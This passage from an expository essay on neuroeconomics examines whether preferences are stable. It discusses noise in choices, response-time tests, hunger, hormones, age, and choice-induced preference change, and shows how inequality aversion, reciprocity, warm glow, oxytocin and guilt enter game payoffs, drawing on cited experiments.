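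If this is right, someone could show the common-ratio effect even though her preferences satisfied independence, because she would be applying them to the wrong probabilities. An economist would still need the weights to describe her choices, but they would no longer be part of her preferences, and they should change when she gets used to a different range of probabilities. A fixed weighting function can't explain such a change. The dot experiment shows that perceptual judgements can adapt in this way, but it involved no gambles.

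### Recovering a preference from noisy choices

Random utility models explain little about where the randomness in choices comes from. In 2019 Ryan Webb, Paul Glimcher and others proposed a neural random utility model that separates its sources. In the model, each option's subjective value fluctuates from trial to trial, and the brain adds more noise when it compares the values. Scanners also measure these values with some error. The team applied the model to brain scans of people who looked at consumer goods and later chose among them, and found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped predict the choices.

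With good enough measurements, researchers could use this model to learn whether a person wavers because her values fluctuate or because she compares them badly. But they could not use it alone to separate taste from misperception, because if someone underestimates a prize before she values it, her subjective value already includes the error. De Hollander and colleagues similarly argue that earlier searches for subjective value in the brain may have picked up perceptual errors along with valuation.

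The time people take to choose is a cheaper source of evidence. Choices alone don't reveal a preference unless we make assumptions about the noise. Suppose someone picks an apple over a banana 80 times out of 100. If the apple's utility was higher by 1 on those 80 occasions and the banana's was higher by 5 on the other 20, then the banana's utility was higher by 0.2 on average, even though the person usually picked the apple.

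Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that response times would expose this pattern. People decide faster when the difference in utility is large, so her 20 choices of the banana would be quick. Let p be the share of choices that go to the apple, and let F_apple(t) and F_banana(t) be the shares of apple and banana choices that she makes within t seconds. The authors prove that the apple's underlying utility is at least as high as the banana's if

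(1 − p) · F_banana(t) ≤ p · F_apple(t) for every t.

In other words, she must have chosen the banana no more often than the apple within any time limit we set. The proof assumes only that larger differences in utility lead to faster choices, and nothing about the shape of the noise. If the noise is symmetric, we can even use response times to rank options that a person never compared with each other. Someone who chooses a cherry over an apple slowly, but a cherry over a banana quickly, probably prefers the apple to the banana. We measure her speed here by a percentile of her response times that depends on how often she chose the cherry.

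This is a real gain for revealed preference, and it requires only response times, not brain scans. But it doesn't solve the problem that Khaw and colleagues raise. Their chooser's estimates favour $10 over a 55 per cent chance of $20 on average. If she also decides faster when her estimates are further apart, the test will confirm a preference for the $10, even though she values money linearly and the gamble pays more on average. The method removes the effects of noise that averages out, but not the bias that comes from shrinking estimates towards a prior.

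### When choices and stated values disagree

Noise also complicates one of the best-known arguments that people have no stable preferences. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that many people choose a safe gamble over a risky one but then put a higher price on the risky one. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce such results. Suppose everyone in a group slightly prefers the safe gamble. They choose it 90 per cent of the time but price it higher only 60 per cent of the time, because naming prices is a noisier task. The group then looks more risk-averse in its choices than in its prices, even though each person's preferences are the same in both tasks.

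A re-analysis covered 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. In about 70 to 80 per cent of them, people had seemed more risk-averse when choosing. Yet even under the strictest assumptions about noise, stable preferences could be rejected in only 20 per cent of the earlier experiments and 12 per cent of the newer ones.

The result was different when the team ran a more sensitive test, which used the choices and valuations that the newer experiments had recorded from the same people. They rejected stable preferences in roughly 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. Neither choices nor valuations were consistently more risk-averse. People tended to be more risk-averse in their choices when they compared a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, but more risk-averse in their valuations when the lottery had three outcomes.

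These tests assume that the noise in each task is symmetric and so doesn't bias the answers. The kind of noise Khaw and colleagues describe does bias them, by different amounts in different tasks. For example, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) predicts that the size of the stakes affects risk attitudes more when people name a dollar value than when they choose between two options. A rejection in O'Donoghue's tests could therefore mean that people want different things in the two tasks, or that they want the same thing but misjudge the options differently.

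## How far preferences hold steady over time and bodily state

Suppose someone chooses coffee over water at nine o'clock and water over coffee at noon. Her taste may have changed. Or her taste may be the same, because she has always wanted coffee when she wakes up and water after three cups. Her beliefs may have changed because she read a warning about caffeine. Or she may have pressed the wrong button on the machine. Her two choices fit all four explanations, but an economist who wants to predict her next choice needs to know which is right.

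State-dependent utility handles the three cups by replacing u(x) with u(x, s), where s describes the chooser's condition, such as the number of cups she has drunk. The function stays the same all day, so her reversal breaks no axiom. But economists must know s, and observe choices at several values of s, before they can predict anything. If they instead infer s from the choices, they can explain away any reversal after the fact, as they could with the visitor who went home when his friend offered him cocaine.

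State-dependent utility also makes it harder to separate tastes from beliefs. Suppose someone is indifferent between a promise of £2 if she is ill next week and a promise of £1 if she is well. She may think illness is half as likely as health, or she may think they are equally likely but find money half as useful when she is ill. Expected utility multiplies probability by utility, so her bets would be the same in both cases, and an economist would have to ask her what she expects to tell them apart.

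In 1977 the Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They thought that an economist who can explain any new behaviour by a new taste will stop looking for changes in prices and incomes. Their best-known example is a person who listens to more music the more she has already heard. They suggest that she wants musical enjoyment, and that past listening has made her better at producing it. If an hour of listening used to give her one unit of enjoyment and now gives her two, the price of a unit, measured in her time, has fallen from an hour to half an hour. If she wants more than twice as much enjoyment at the lower price, she will spend more hours listening, even though her taste for enjoyment hasn't changed.

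The thesis that preferences are stable is hard to refute because a defender can explain almost any change in choices by supposing a hidden skill. The strongest evidence against it would be a person's choices shifting in a consistent direction while the prices she faces and her income, skills, information and bodily needs all stay the same.

### Thirst within a session

Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, tracked two monkeys' choices between bundles of drinks as the monkeys drank their fill. At the start, one monkey was indifferent between 0.6 ml of blackcurrant juice alone and a bundle of 0.1 ml of blackcurrant with 0.3 ml of grape, so the grape juice was worth 0.5 ml of blackcurrant. As the session went on, the monkey needed more and more blackcurrant alongside the same 0.3 ml of grape to value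 the bundle as much as the 0.6 ml of blackcurrant alone. If it had needed 0.4 ml, for example, the grape would have been worth only 0.2 ml. Water, mango juice and apple juice also lost value faster than blackcurrant, while peach juice lost value more slowly.

Of 98 orbitofrontal neurons that had followed the value of the chosen bundle, 82 changed their responses during satiety. In one neuron, the peak response to grape juice fell by 75 per cent and the peak response to blackcurrant by 29 per cent. But many neurons changed in the opposite direction to the one a fall in value would require. The team tested 55 neurons that normally fired more for better bundles, using an empty bundle as the only alternative. During satiety, 31 fired less, but 21 fired more. The team's population averages come from the 31, so they overstate how closely the value cells as a whole matched behaviour.

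Economists don't need a new theory for the monkeys' choices. Suppose a monkey has already drunk G of grape juice and B of blackcurrant, and each choice adds a little more of each, g and b. It can maximise a fixed function

U(G + g, B + b).

If a subject tires of grape juice sooner than blackcurrant, the amount of blackcurrant that grape juice is worth to them falls as the totals drunk rise. This reduces predictive power only slightly, because the totals are easy to measure and the same totals should always give the same exchange rate between the juices.

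The recordings might reveal a loss of value, shared by both juices, that choices can't show. If both juices lost half their value, the monkey would go on choosing as before. The 29 per cent fall in the response to blackcurrant could reflect such a loss, although a neuron's firing can also drift during a long recording for other reasons.

### Hunger, sleep and gambling

A monkey drinks its juice at once, but a hungry person who gambles for money will probably spend her winnings after she has eaten. If utility depends on her state when she enjoys the outcome, hunger should change what she chooses for lunch but not how she gambles.

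In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) tested 70 people twice after an overnight fast, once with a protein shake before the test and once without. Each time, participants made 190 choices between tasty and healthy foods, 190 between smaller book vouchers soon and larger ones later, and 190 about dividing money between themselves and a charity. They chose tasty food more often when hungry, though this result was only just statistically significant. Hunger had no detectable effect on how often they chose the patient or the generous option, contrary to the team's preregistered prediction and some earlier studies.

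Eye-tracking and a fitted model suggest that hunger changed food choices in two ways. Hungry people gave taste more weight, which a state-dependent utility function can represent. They also seemed to ignore a food's health label unless they were looking at it, which is closer to an error than to a change in preference.

Evidence on risk is less consistent. *State Dependent Valuation* (2013) reports that people were on average more willing to gamble for money, food and water when hungry and thirsty. But individuals did not all change in the same direction. Their risk attitudes varied widely after they had eaten and drunk, but converged on mild risk aversion when they were hungry and thirsty. In *Trait and State-Dependent Risk Attitude of Monkeys* (2019), monkeys became more willing to gamble as they accumulated rewards, the reverse of the average human result.

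Geysen, Brands and colleagues (2026) tested for a larger effect of hunger on gambling in *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, and did not find one. They gave men choices between a certain €20 and a chance of winning up to €80. In one experiment, 37 men chose both after about eight and a half hours without food and after eating normally. They gambled slightly less when hungry (a median of 39 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent), and the data favoured no effect over the predicted increase by about three to one. In another, 40 men gambled slightly more after a sleepless night, but the evidence was inconclusive. Brain activity followed subjective value in both experiments, and the researchers detected no difference between states. The experiments had enough participants to detect an effect as large as the average in two earlier studies, but could have missed a much smaller one. The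 brain comparison for hunger included only 26 men, so it was even less able to detect a difference.

Hunger may matter more when people learn the odds for themselves. In *Gambling on an empty stomach* (2023), a 14-hour fast changed choices between gambles people had learned about from experience, mainly by making them less willing to take risks for high rewards. It did not change their choices when the experimenters described the odds. A changed taste for risk should have affected both kinds of choice, so hunger may instead have altered what people learned or remembered, which would be a change in belief.

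A utility function u(x, s) can fit any of these results if s is the person's hunger when she chooses. But her ranking of next month's payments could then change after lunch, and an economist would need to know when she last ate to predict how she will invest. The 2026 experiments suggest that this information would add little to predictions about money.

### Stress hormones

In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences*, Kandasamy and colleagues (2014) found that cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, rose by 68 per cent in London traders during a volatile period. They then raised it by about the same amount for eight days in volunteers, who numbered 36 according to *Understanding Risky Behavior* (2017). Each volunteer took hydrocortisone and a placebo at different times, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. Prolonged high cortisol made people more risk-averse.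 It also distorted men's weighting of probabilities more than women's. If the same happens to traders, a crash could reduce their appetite for risk just as prices are falling. This would give a bodily cause for the changing risk aversion that some economists use to explain stock returns.

A year later, *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets* (Cueva, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reported the opposite result, that cortisol made people take more risks. The length of exposure might explain the conflict. Kandasamy's team had expected a brief rise in cortisol to encourage risk-taking, if it had any effect, and a long one to discourage it. *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner* (2016) likewise reports that people were less risk-averse soon after a stressful experience but not later.

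But experiments with brief doses also have conflicting results. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (2024), a review, reports that people invested more in a risky asset after 100 mg of hydrocortisone and chose riskier gambles after 40 mg. In another study it covers, 50 mg of cortisone had no effect on a task in which people earn more by pumping up a balloon but lose everything if it bursts. In yet another, people took fewer risks for gains after only 10 mg of hydrocortisone. The studies differ in dose, drug and task, and nobody can yet say which difference matters.

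Cueva's experiment also shows how to separate beliefs from tastes. Both testosterone and cortisol led to riskier choices, but only testosterone made people more optimistic about price changes. *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking* (2018) infers that testosterone may work through beliefs, while cortisol acts more directly on the appetite for risk. The review cautions that nearly all the evidence comes from men.

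A utility function that depends on cortisol can fit a finding of more caution, less caution or no change. But to use it, an economist would have to measure the hormone and find out how long it had been high, and she still could not be confident about the direction of its effect.

### Risk attitudes over a lifetime

Older people tend to be less willing to gamble for rewards than younger people. *Neuroanatomy accounts for age-related changes in risk preferences* (2016) links this to the right posterior parietal cortex, which loses grey matter as people age. People with less grey matter there were less tolerant of risk, and grey matter volume accounted for the age-related change in risk tolerance better than age itself did.

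The link between grey matter and risk-taking may run through perception rather than taste. Parts of the parietal cortex represent numbers, and Khaw and colleagues' theory predicts that people who represent amounts less precisely will gamble less. If so, ageing changes a skill, and Stigler and Becker could still claim that tastes are stable. But the link itself is uncertain, because *High Self-Control Reduces Risk Preference* (2019) reports the opposite relationship, with people who had more grey matter in the right posterior parietal cortex gambling less. Economists can easily add age to a utility function, since they usually know how old people are. Adding grey matter would require a scan, and the two studies imply opposite adjustments to the prediction.

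Comparing old and young people doesn't show how much any one person changes, so researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. Some measures were questionnaires about willingness to take risks, some recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking, and others were choice tasks such as lotteries.

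The team estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that was not random error. The average was 0.61 for questionnaires about willingness to take risks and 0.60 for reports of risky behaviour, but only 0.25 for choice tasks. Questionnaire answers were slightly less stable than measures of major personality traits, and most stable in middle age. Correlations between repeated answers also fell as the interval between measurements grew, so some of the change was real.

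Economists trust choices most as evidence of preference, but choices are the measure with the lowest test-retest reliability, which is awkward for revealed preference. This low reliability does not show that preferences are unstable, because a measure with a reliability of 0.25 would give quite different results in two sessions even if nobody's preferences had changed.

Error can't explain why the measures disagree so much with one another, however. Even if a questionnaire and a choice task measured exactly the same trait, noise would limit the correlation between them to the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

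√(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39.

The correlations between different kinds of measure were about 0.1 or lower. Correcting for noise would raise a correlation of 0.1 only to about 0.26. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed. Agreement is weak partly because choice tasks are mostly about money, while questionnaires also cover health, work and leisure.

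State-dependent utility could account for a gradual change in preferences with age, but not for someone who looks cautious in a lottery and bold on a questionnaire on the same afternoon, because her bodily state is the same for both. An economist could give her a different utility function for each kind of risk, but could then no longer predict her behavior in one setting from her choices in another.

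### Whether choosing changes what people like

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm reported that people came to like things more after choosing them. In the usual version of his experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists traditionally attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good, which people relieve by changing their opinion of the options.

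If the act of choosing changes a person's preferences, that would be a serious problem for the stable-tastes thesis, because the chooser has consumed nothing and learned nothing new about the items. It would also be a problem for revealed preference, because the choice would alter the preference it was supposed to reveal.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the experiment can produce this result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a person's true liking is 6.6 for poster A and 7.4 for poster B, but random error leads her to rate both at 7. She picks B 80 per cent of the time because she really does like it more. Her second ratings will average 6.6 and 7.4, whichever poster she picks. When she has picked B, the chosen poster appears to gain 0.4 and the rejected one to lose 0.4, a spread of 0.8. When she has picked A, the spread is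 −0.8. On average it is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.48.

Her choice has told us something about her taste that her first ratings missed, and the second ratings merely confirm it.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found the same pattern. The false effect was larger for difficult choices than for easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts for the real effect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof does not hold in general. But the problem does arise in practice. Chen and Risen showed this with a control group that rated the items twice before choosing, so their choices could not have affected either rating. Between the two ratings, the items they later chose still rose relative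 to the ones they later rejected.

Researchers can therefore estimate the real effect by comparing people who choose after the first rating but before the second with people who choose after both. Keise Izuma and colleagues did this in an fMRI experiment. Ratings changed more when the choice came between them, and activity in the ventral striatum showed a similar pattern. This is better evidence than the earlier imaging studies, which lacked the control, so their results could have reflected existing preferences rather than new ones. The evidence is still not strong, because the difference in ratings was significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for a change in one direction.

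Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between two holiday destinations, which they said would flash up too briefly to see. Only nonsense flashed up, so the choices could not reflect any preference. People still gave higher ratings to destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them.

Better controls have reduced the measured effect of choice on preferences but have not eliminated it. An earlier meta-analysis estimated it at 0.61 standard deviations. Izuma and Murayama found an average of 0.26 in four studies with such controls. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with no evidence that the omission of unpublished failures had inflated it.

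Most of this evidence consists of ratings, and rating a holiday highly has no consequences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, looked for the effect in choices with real money. They first offered people a target lottery, such as a 56 per cent chance of £3.60 and otherwise £1.20, alongside another that was obviously better or worse. They decided at random whether the other lottery would be better or worse, which let them control whether people rejected or chose the target without deceiving them. People then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

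Among the 586 people who always took the obviously better lottery, those who had chosen the target lotteries picked them an average of 6.05 times out of 8 in the later choices, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The experiment was preregistered and large enough to detect a small effect, so it is good evidence that merely choosing a lottery doesn't make people like it more. But people feel little regret about turning down a plainly worse lottery, so the result leaves open whether a hard choice, such as one between two jobs, changes what people want.

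Even if choosing something makes people rate it more highly, the change may be in their beliefs rather than their tastes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe a shopper who isn't sure whether she likes a shampoo but remembers buying it before, and concludes that she must like it. She may have forgotten that it was on special offer. Her taste in shampoo hasn't changed, but she is wrong about what it is. The same kind of inference could explain why Sharot's volunteers gave higher ratings to destinations they only thought they had chosen.

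An economist could also account for the effect by including past choices in the state s. But unlike hunger or age, this state changes every time she asks someone to choose. To work out what the person originally wanted, she would first need to know how much each choice alters the next.

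## Social preferences and what a payoff is in a game

Almost all the choices described so far affected only the chooser, but choices in a game also affect other people. The payoffs in a game are utilities, and a player's utility can depend on how everyone fares. Game theory therefore allows players to care about how their choices affect others, though critics sometimes object that it assumes they don't. Experimenters hand out money, but a table of money amounts isn't enough to describe a game, because it leaves out what the players want.

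In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a stranger, the responder, a share of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. If both care only about their own money, the responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, call this the "standard economic solution". They also report that real proposers most often offer about half, and that responders refuse offers of around 20 per cent about half the time.

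A responder who refuses $2 doesn't care only about her own money, but she may still be maximising her utility. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that would explain her refusal:

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0),

where x is her money, y is the other player's, a is how much she dislikes being behind, and b is how much she dislikes being ahead. If she accepts 2 units out of 10, the proposer keeps 8 and her utility is 2 − 6a. If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore refuses if a is greater than 1/3.

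In general, she refuses any offer below 10a/(1 + 2a). If a is 1, she refuses anything under 3.33, so a proposer who knows this should offer slightly more, even if he is entirely selfish. With these payoffs, ordinary game theory predicts fairly generous offers.

A theorist who chose new payoffs after every experiment could explain any result. Fehr and Schmidt's function is testable only if a and b stay the same across situations.

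### What refusals reveal without a scanner

In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006) had 52 responders play a version of the game with 20 Swiss francs at stake. Each responder played 20 rounds, each with a different partner who could offer only 4, 6, 8 or 10 francs. The table compares the responders' decisions with Fehr and Schmidt's function.

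| Offer | Utility of accepting | Refuses if a is above | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 francs | 4 − 12a | 1/3 | 24% |
| 6 francs | 6 − 8a | 3/4 | 67% |
| 8 francs | 8 − 4a | 2 | 99% |

These percentages come from the ten rounds in which the partner decided what to offer. In the other ten, a computer drew the offer at random, but the partner still stood to receive the rest of the money. Someone who only disliked having less than the partner would treat the two kinds of round alike, but responders accepted 4 francs 67 per cent of the time when the computer set the offer. On Fehr and Schmidt's account, a was above 1/3 in about three quarters of decisions about human offers but in only one third of decisions about computer offers.

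So a fixed dislike of inequality can't explain all the refusals. Responders also seem to have wanted to punish partners who had treated them unfairly, a motive economists call reciprocity. Sanfey's responders refused low offers more often from people than from computers, but this is weaker evidence for reciprocity, because when the computer was the partner, there was no other person who could end up with more than the responder.

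Punishment doesn't explain every refusal either. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gives up her own share but the proposer keeps his. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of responders refused unfair offers. If the offer is 2 out of 10, refusing lowers a responder's utility from 2 − 6a to −8a, so inequality aversion predicts that she will accept. She can't be trying to reduce the proposer's earnings, since her refusal doesn't affect them. She may be expressing anger or protecting her self-respect. Researchers learned all this by changing the rules of the game and observing people's choices.

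### From an active region to a motive

Sanfey and colleagues looked for the motive more directly by scanning 19 responders with fMRI. Each responder played ten rounds with people and ten with a computer, and in ten more received money for pressing a button. The responders had met their ten human partners beforehand, but the experimenters had set the offers in advance. Unfair offers from people produced more activity than fair ones in several regions, including the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. The insula was more active for $1 offers than for $2 offers, and responders with more activity there refused more unfair offers (a correlation of 0.45 on the right side). Because other studies had linked the insula to anger and disgust, the team concluded that negative emotion contributes to refusals.

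This is a reverse inference, and it can't distinguish anger from a dislike of getting less than the proposer if both activate the insula about equally often. The comparison with computer partners doesn't help much, because a responder playing a computer has no one to be angry with or envy.

The insula is also active when people have no reason to be angry at anyone. *Equitable decision making is associated with neural markers of intrinsic value* reports activity there when people themselves made unequal divisions. *The Critical Role of the Right Dorsal and Ventral Anterior Insula* describes the right insula as important in many kinds of task for detecting whatever stands out. An unfair offer certainly stands out. Sanfey's scans are therefore reasonable evidence that something about unfair offers matters to responders, but poor evidence of what that something is.

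Neuroskeptic, in *Is Your Brain A Communist?*, quotes the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, who thinks such inferences are most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test in other ways. Knoch's experiment was a test of this kind.

### Which impulse needs controlling

Unfair offers also activated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that many neuroscientists associate with self-control. Sanfey and colleagues suggested that it represents the goal of making money, which competes with an emotional urge to refuse. On this view, someone who turns down $2 has failed to control her anger. Knoch and colleagues pointed out that the reverse was equally plausible. The urge might be to take the money, and the region might help people resist it and act on their sense of fairness.

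If the region restrains anger, disrupting it should make people refuse more unfair offers, whereas if it restrains greed, they should refuse fewer. Before the game, Knoch and colleagues applied magnetic pulses for 15 minutes to the right side of the region in 19 responders and to the left side in 17, and gave another 16 sham stimulation. Responders accepted 45 per cent of the 4-franc offers from people after right-side stimulation, 15 per cent after left-side stimulation and 9 per cent after sham stimulation.

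The result counts against Sanfey's account of the region. Observing ordinary choices could not have provided this evidence, because a refusal looks the same whether the person lost their temper or resisted greed. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the groups were small and the difference between the right and left sides was barely significant (p = 0.049).

All three groups rated the 4-franc offer as very unfair. Those with a disrupted right side also accepted it almost as quickly as an equal split, whereas the others took much longer. Knoch and colleagues conclude that the people with a disrupted right side still recognised unfairness but were less able to resist the money. When a computer had set the offer, the stimulation made no significant difference, as we would expect if people had little desire to punish in that case.

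But a change in taste could produce the same results. Suppose stimulation lowered a responder's a from 0.5 to 0.2. Her utility from accepting 4 francs would rise from −2 to 1.6, so she would accept. She could still rate the offer as unfair, because people can recognise unfairness without caring enough to give up 4 francs over it. To show that she had lost self-control, the researchers would need evidence that she wanted to refuse, or regretted accepting. Their description of the region as an organ of self-control is itself a reverse inference, because it rests partly on other studies of what activates the region.

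This ambiguity affects what we should write in the payoff table. If her taste changed, her payoff from accepting is now positive. If her self-control failed, her payoff could be either the number that fits what she does or the number that fits what she would endorse. In a 2008 review, Loewenstein, Rick and Cohen argue that neuroeconomics has mainly challenged the assumption that a decision comes from a single, coherent maximisation of utility. A game theorist who only wants to predict what she will do can use the number that fits her behaviour, whatever process produces it.

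### Responses to other people's money

Fehr and Schmidt's b, the dislike of being ahead, is harder to detect in the ultimatum game, because a proposer may make a generous offer only to avoid a refusal. In 2010 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues looked for it in the brain. They paid 20 pairs of men $30 each and then gave one man in each pair, chosen at random, a $50 bonus. In the scanner, the men rated the appeal of possible further payments to themselves and to their partners. Caltech, where some of the researchers worked, reports that reward regions in the richer men's brains responded more to money for their partners than to money for themselves, and that the poorer men showed the opposite pattern.

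Suppose we treat this activity as the utility of a richer man who has $80 while his partner has $30. Another dollar for the partner adds b to his utility, while another dollar for himself adds 1 − b, because it also widens the gap. The partner's dollar adds more only if b is greater than 1/2. But each dollar he gives his partner costs him $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so with b above 1/2 he should, surprisingly, want to give away $25, leaving them with $55 each.

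The experiment didn't offer him that choice, and his ratings suggest that he might not have made it. As Neuroskeptic notes, the richer men's brain activity was more egalitarian than their ratings. They may have been more generous than they realised. Or their reward regions may have adapted to large amounts after they won $50, so that they responded less to further gains of their own and their response to their partners' money looked large by comparison. Even if the activity reflects a liking for the payments to their partners, it doesn't show why they liked them. Colin Camerer, one of the researchers, suggests that the payments relieved their guilt at having more.

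Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, come closer to connecting such activity with choice. They wanted to separate pure altruism, which is caring how much a charity receives no matter who provides it, from warm glow, which is enjoying the act of giving. Suppose someone plans to give a food bank $30, and the government then takes $20 from her and gives it to the food bank. If she is a pure altruist, she will give only $10 more, because that leaves her and the food bank with the amounts she had planned. If she gives for the warm glow, the tax doesn't substitute for giving the money herself.

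Harbaugh and colleagues gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them as money moved between them and a local food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could accept or reject others. Activity in the ventral striatum rose when the food bank gained money, even when the transfer was compulsory. In ten of the women, reward regions responded more to the food bank's gains than to the woman's own. These ten agreed to 58 per cent of the voluntary transfers that would cost them money, compared with 31 per cent for the other nine.

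This is better evidence of a motive than activity in a brain region alone, because the researchers used responses to transfers the women couldn't control to predict what they did when they had a choice. It also supports the idea of a common neural currency that includes other people's gains. With 19 subjects, though, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The evidence for warm glow is less direct. Parts of the striatum were more active during voluntary transfers than compulsory ones, and the women were about 10 per cent more satisfied with the voluntary ones. Some of this could reflect the freedom to reject bad deals, but a difference remained after the team adjusted for the money at stake. However, as Harbaugh and colleagues acknowledge, the same regions respond more to rewards that depend on a person's own actions, so the women may have enjoyed choosing rather than giving. The scans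 also don't show how much taxes reduce donations, which economists can study with donation records.

### Trust and oxytocin

In the trust game, an investor decides how much money to send to a stranger, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies it, often by three, and the trustee decides how much to return. In 2005 a team led by Ernst Fehr reported that men sent more after inhaling oxytocin, a hormone that influences social behaviour. The hormone seemed to have directly changed a social preference.

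Later studies gave mixed results, so some of the original researchers helped run a much larger replication, with 677 men. Some of the men never met, while others first sat and talked in groups of eight (University of Antwerp, *What makes us trust another person?*). Declerck, Boone and colleagues concluded that oxytocin does not increase trust across all people and situations (*Oxytocin and Trust*). Kroll, Schruers and colleagues tested 211 people and also found no effect (*Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*). When they added 321 people from the replication, they could rule out all but a very small average effect. They also found no sign that the effect depended on how trusting people were to begin with.

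A narrower claim has survived. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (2026), Vogt, Bengart and colleagues recruited 359 men, all of whom had scored low on a questionnaire about trust. Those who received oxytocin sent about 15 per cent more than those who received a placebo. The team had registered this prediction in advance, which makes the result much more credible than a subgroup effect noticed afterwards. Adding 219 low-trusting people from an earlier study raised the estimate to 17 per cent, but that study had already shown signs of the effect, so the new sample gives the fairer test. The result is hard to reconcile with Kroll's finding about baseline trust, unless Kroll's sample included too few distrustful people to reveal a difference.

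Even a reliable effect would not show that oxytocin changes what people want. When the experimenter triples the money, an investor who cares only about her earnings should send it if she expects to get back more than a third of the tripled amount. She might send more because her beliefs have changed and she expects a larger return, or because her preferences have changed and she cares more about the trustee or minds less about being cheated. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr thinks the hormone may raise expectations of cooperation or reduce the fear of being cheated, and the study didn't test which. An economist could begin to separate these explanations by asking investors how much they expected to get back.

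### When the outcome doesn't determine the payoff

Altruism and inequality aversion fit easily into a standard game, which assigns each player a number for each way the game can end. If the trustee cares about the investor, a theorist changes the trustee's numbers and analyses the game as before. Warm glow requires a slightly more detailed description of the outcome, which must record who gave the money as well as who received it.

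Payoffs are harder to write down when a player cares about what could have happened. An offer of 2 out of 10 is more insulting if the proposer could have offered 5 than if 2 was the most he could offer. Unchosen options also seem to affect giving. Hashidate and Yoshihara (2026), in *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving*, discuss an experiment in which 104 people assigned probabilities to different ways of dividing $10 with someone else. For 42 per cent of them, adding an option made an existing one more likely, which violates regularity and so rules out any random utility model for those people. Hashidate and Yoshihara suggest that people feel pressure from the most generous option available. In their worked example, someone who can either keep everything or split it equally chooses the equal split 28.5 per cent of the time. If she can also give everything away, she chooses the equal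 split 32.2 per cent of the time. A theorist can still account for unchosen options in the payoffs, because the rules of the game specify which options each player has.

Guilt is a harder case, because it depends on something that the rules don't specify. Many trustees return money although they will never meet the investor again. One explanation is that they dislike disappointing people. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* gives a utility function for such a trustee:

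U = (1 − θ) · M − θ · max(E − S, 0),

where M is the money she keeps, S is what she returns, E is what she believes the investor expects her to return, and θ measures her sensitivity to guilt. Suppose she has $30 and θ is 0.6. If she returns $10 and thinks the investor expected $10, her utility is 0.4 × 20 = 8. If she returns the same $10 but thinks the investor expected $15, it is 8 − 0.6 × 5 = 5. Both players end up with the same money in each case, and she took the same action, but her payoff is different.

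Chang, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Triangulating the Neural, Psychological, and Economic Bases of Guilt Aversion*, scanned people as they decided how much money to return to an investor who had trusted them. When people returned what they believed the investor expected, the insula, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and a region involved in mentalizing were more active. When they returned less, the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more active. The team interpreted this as support for guilt aversion.

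But Sanfey had taken insula activity as evidence of anger and disgust, so it can't show which emotion a person feels. Chang (2016), in *Guilt Aversion*, a description of the published brain map, also notes that people necessarily earned more on the trials where they returned less. The higher activity in reward regions could therefore reflect the extra money, and the insula activity could reflect the cost of giving it up. To separate guilt from ordinary generosity, researchers have to change what trustees think investors expect and see whether they return a different amount. Asking trustees about these beliefs isn't enough, because generous people may assume that others expect generosity.

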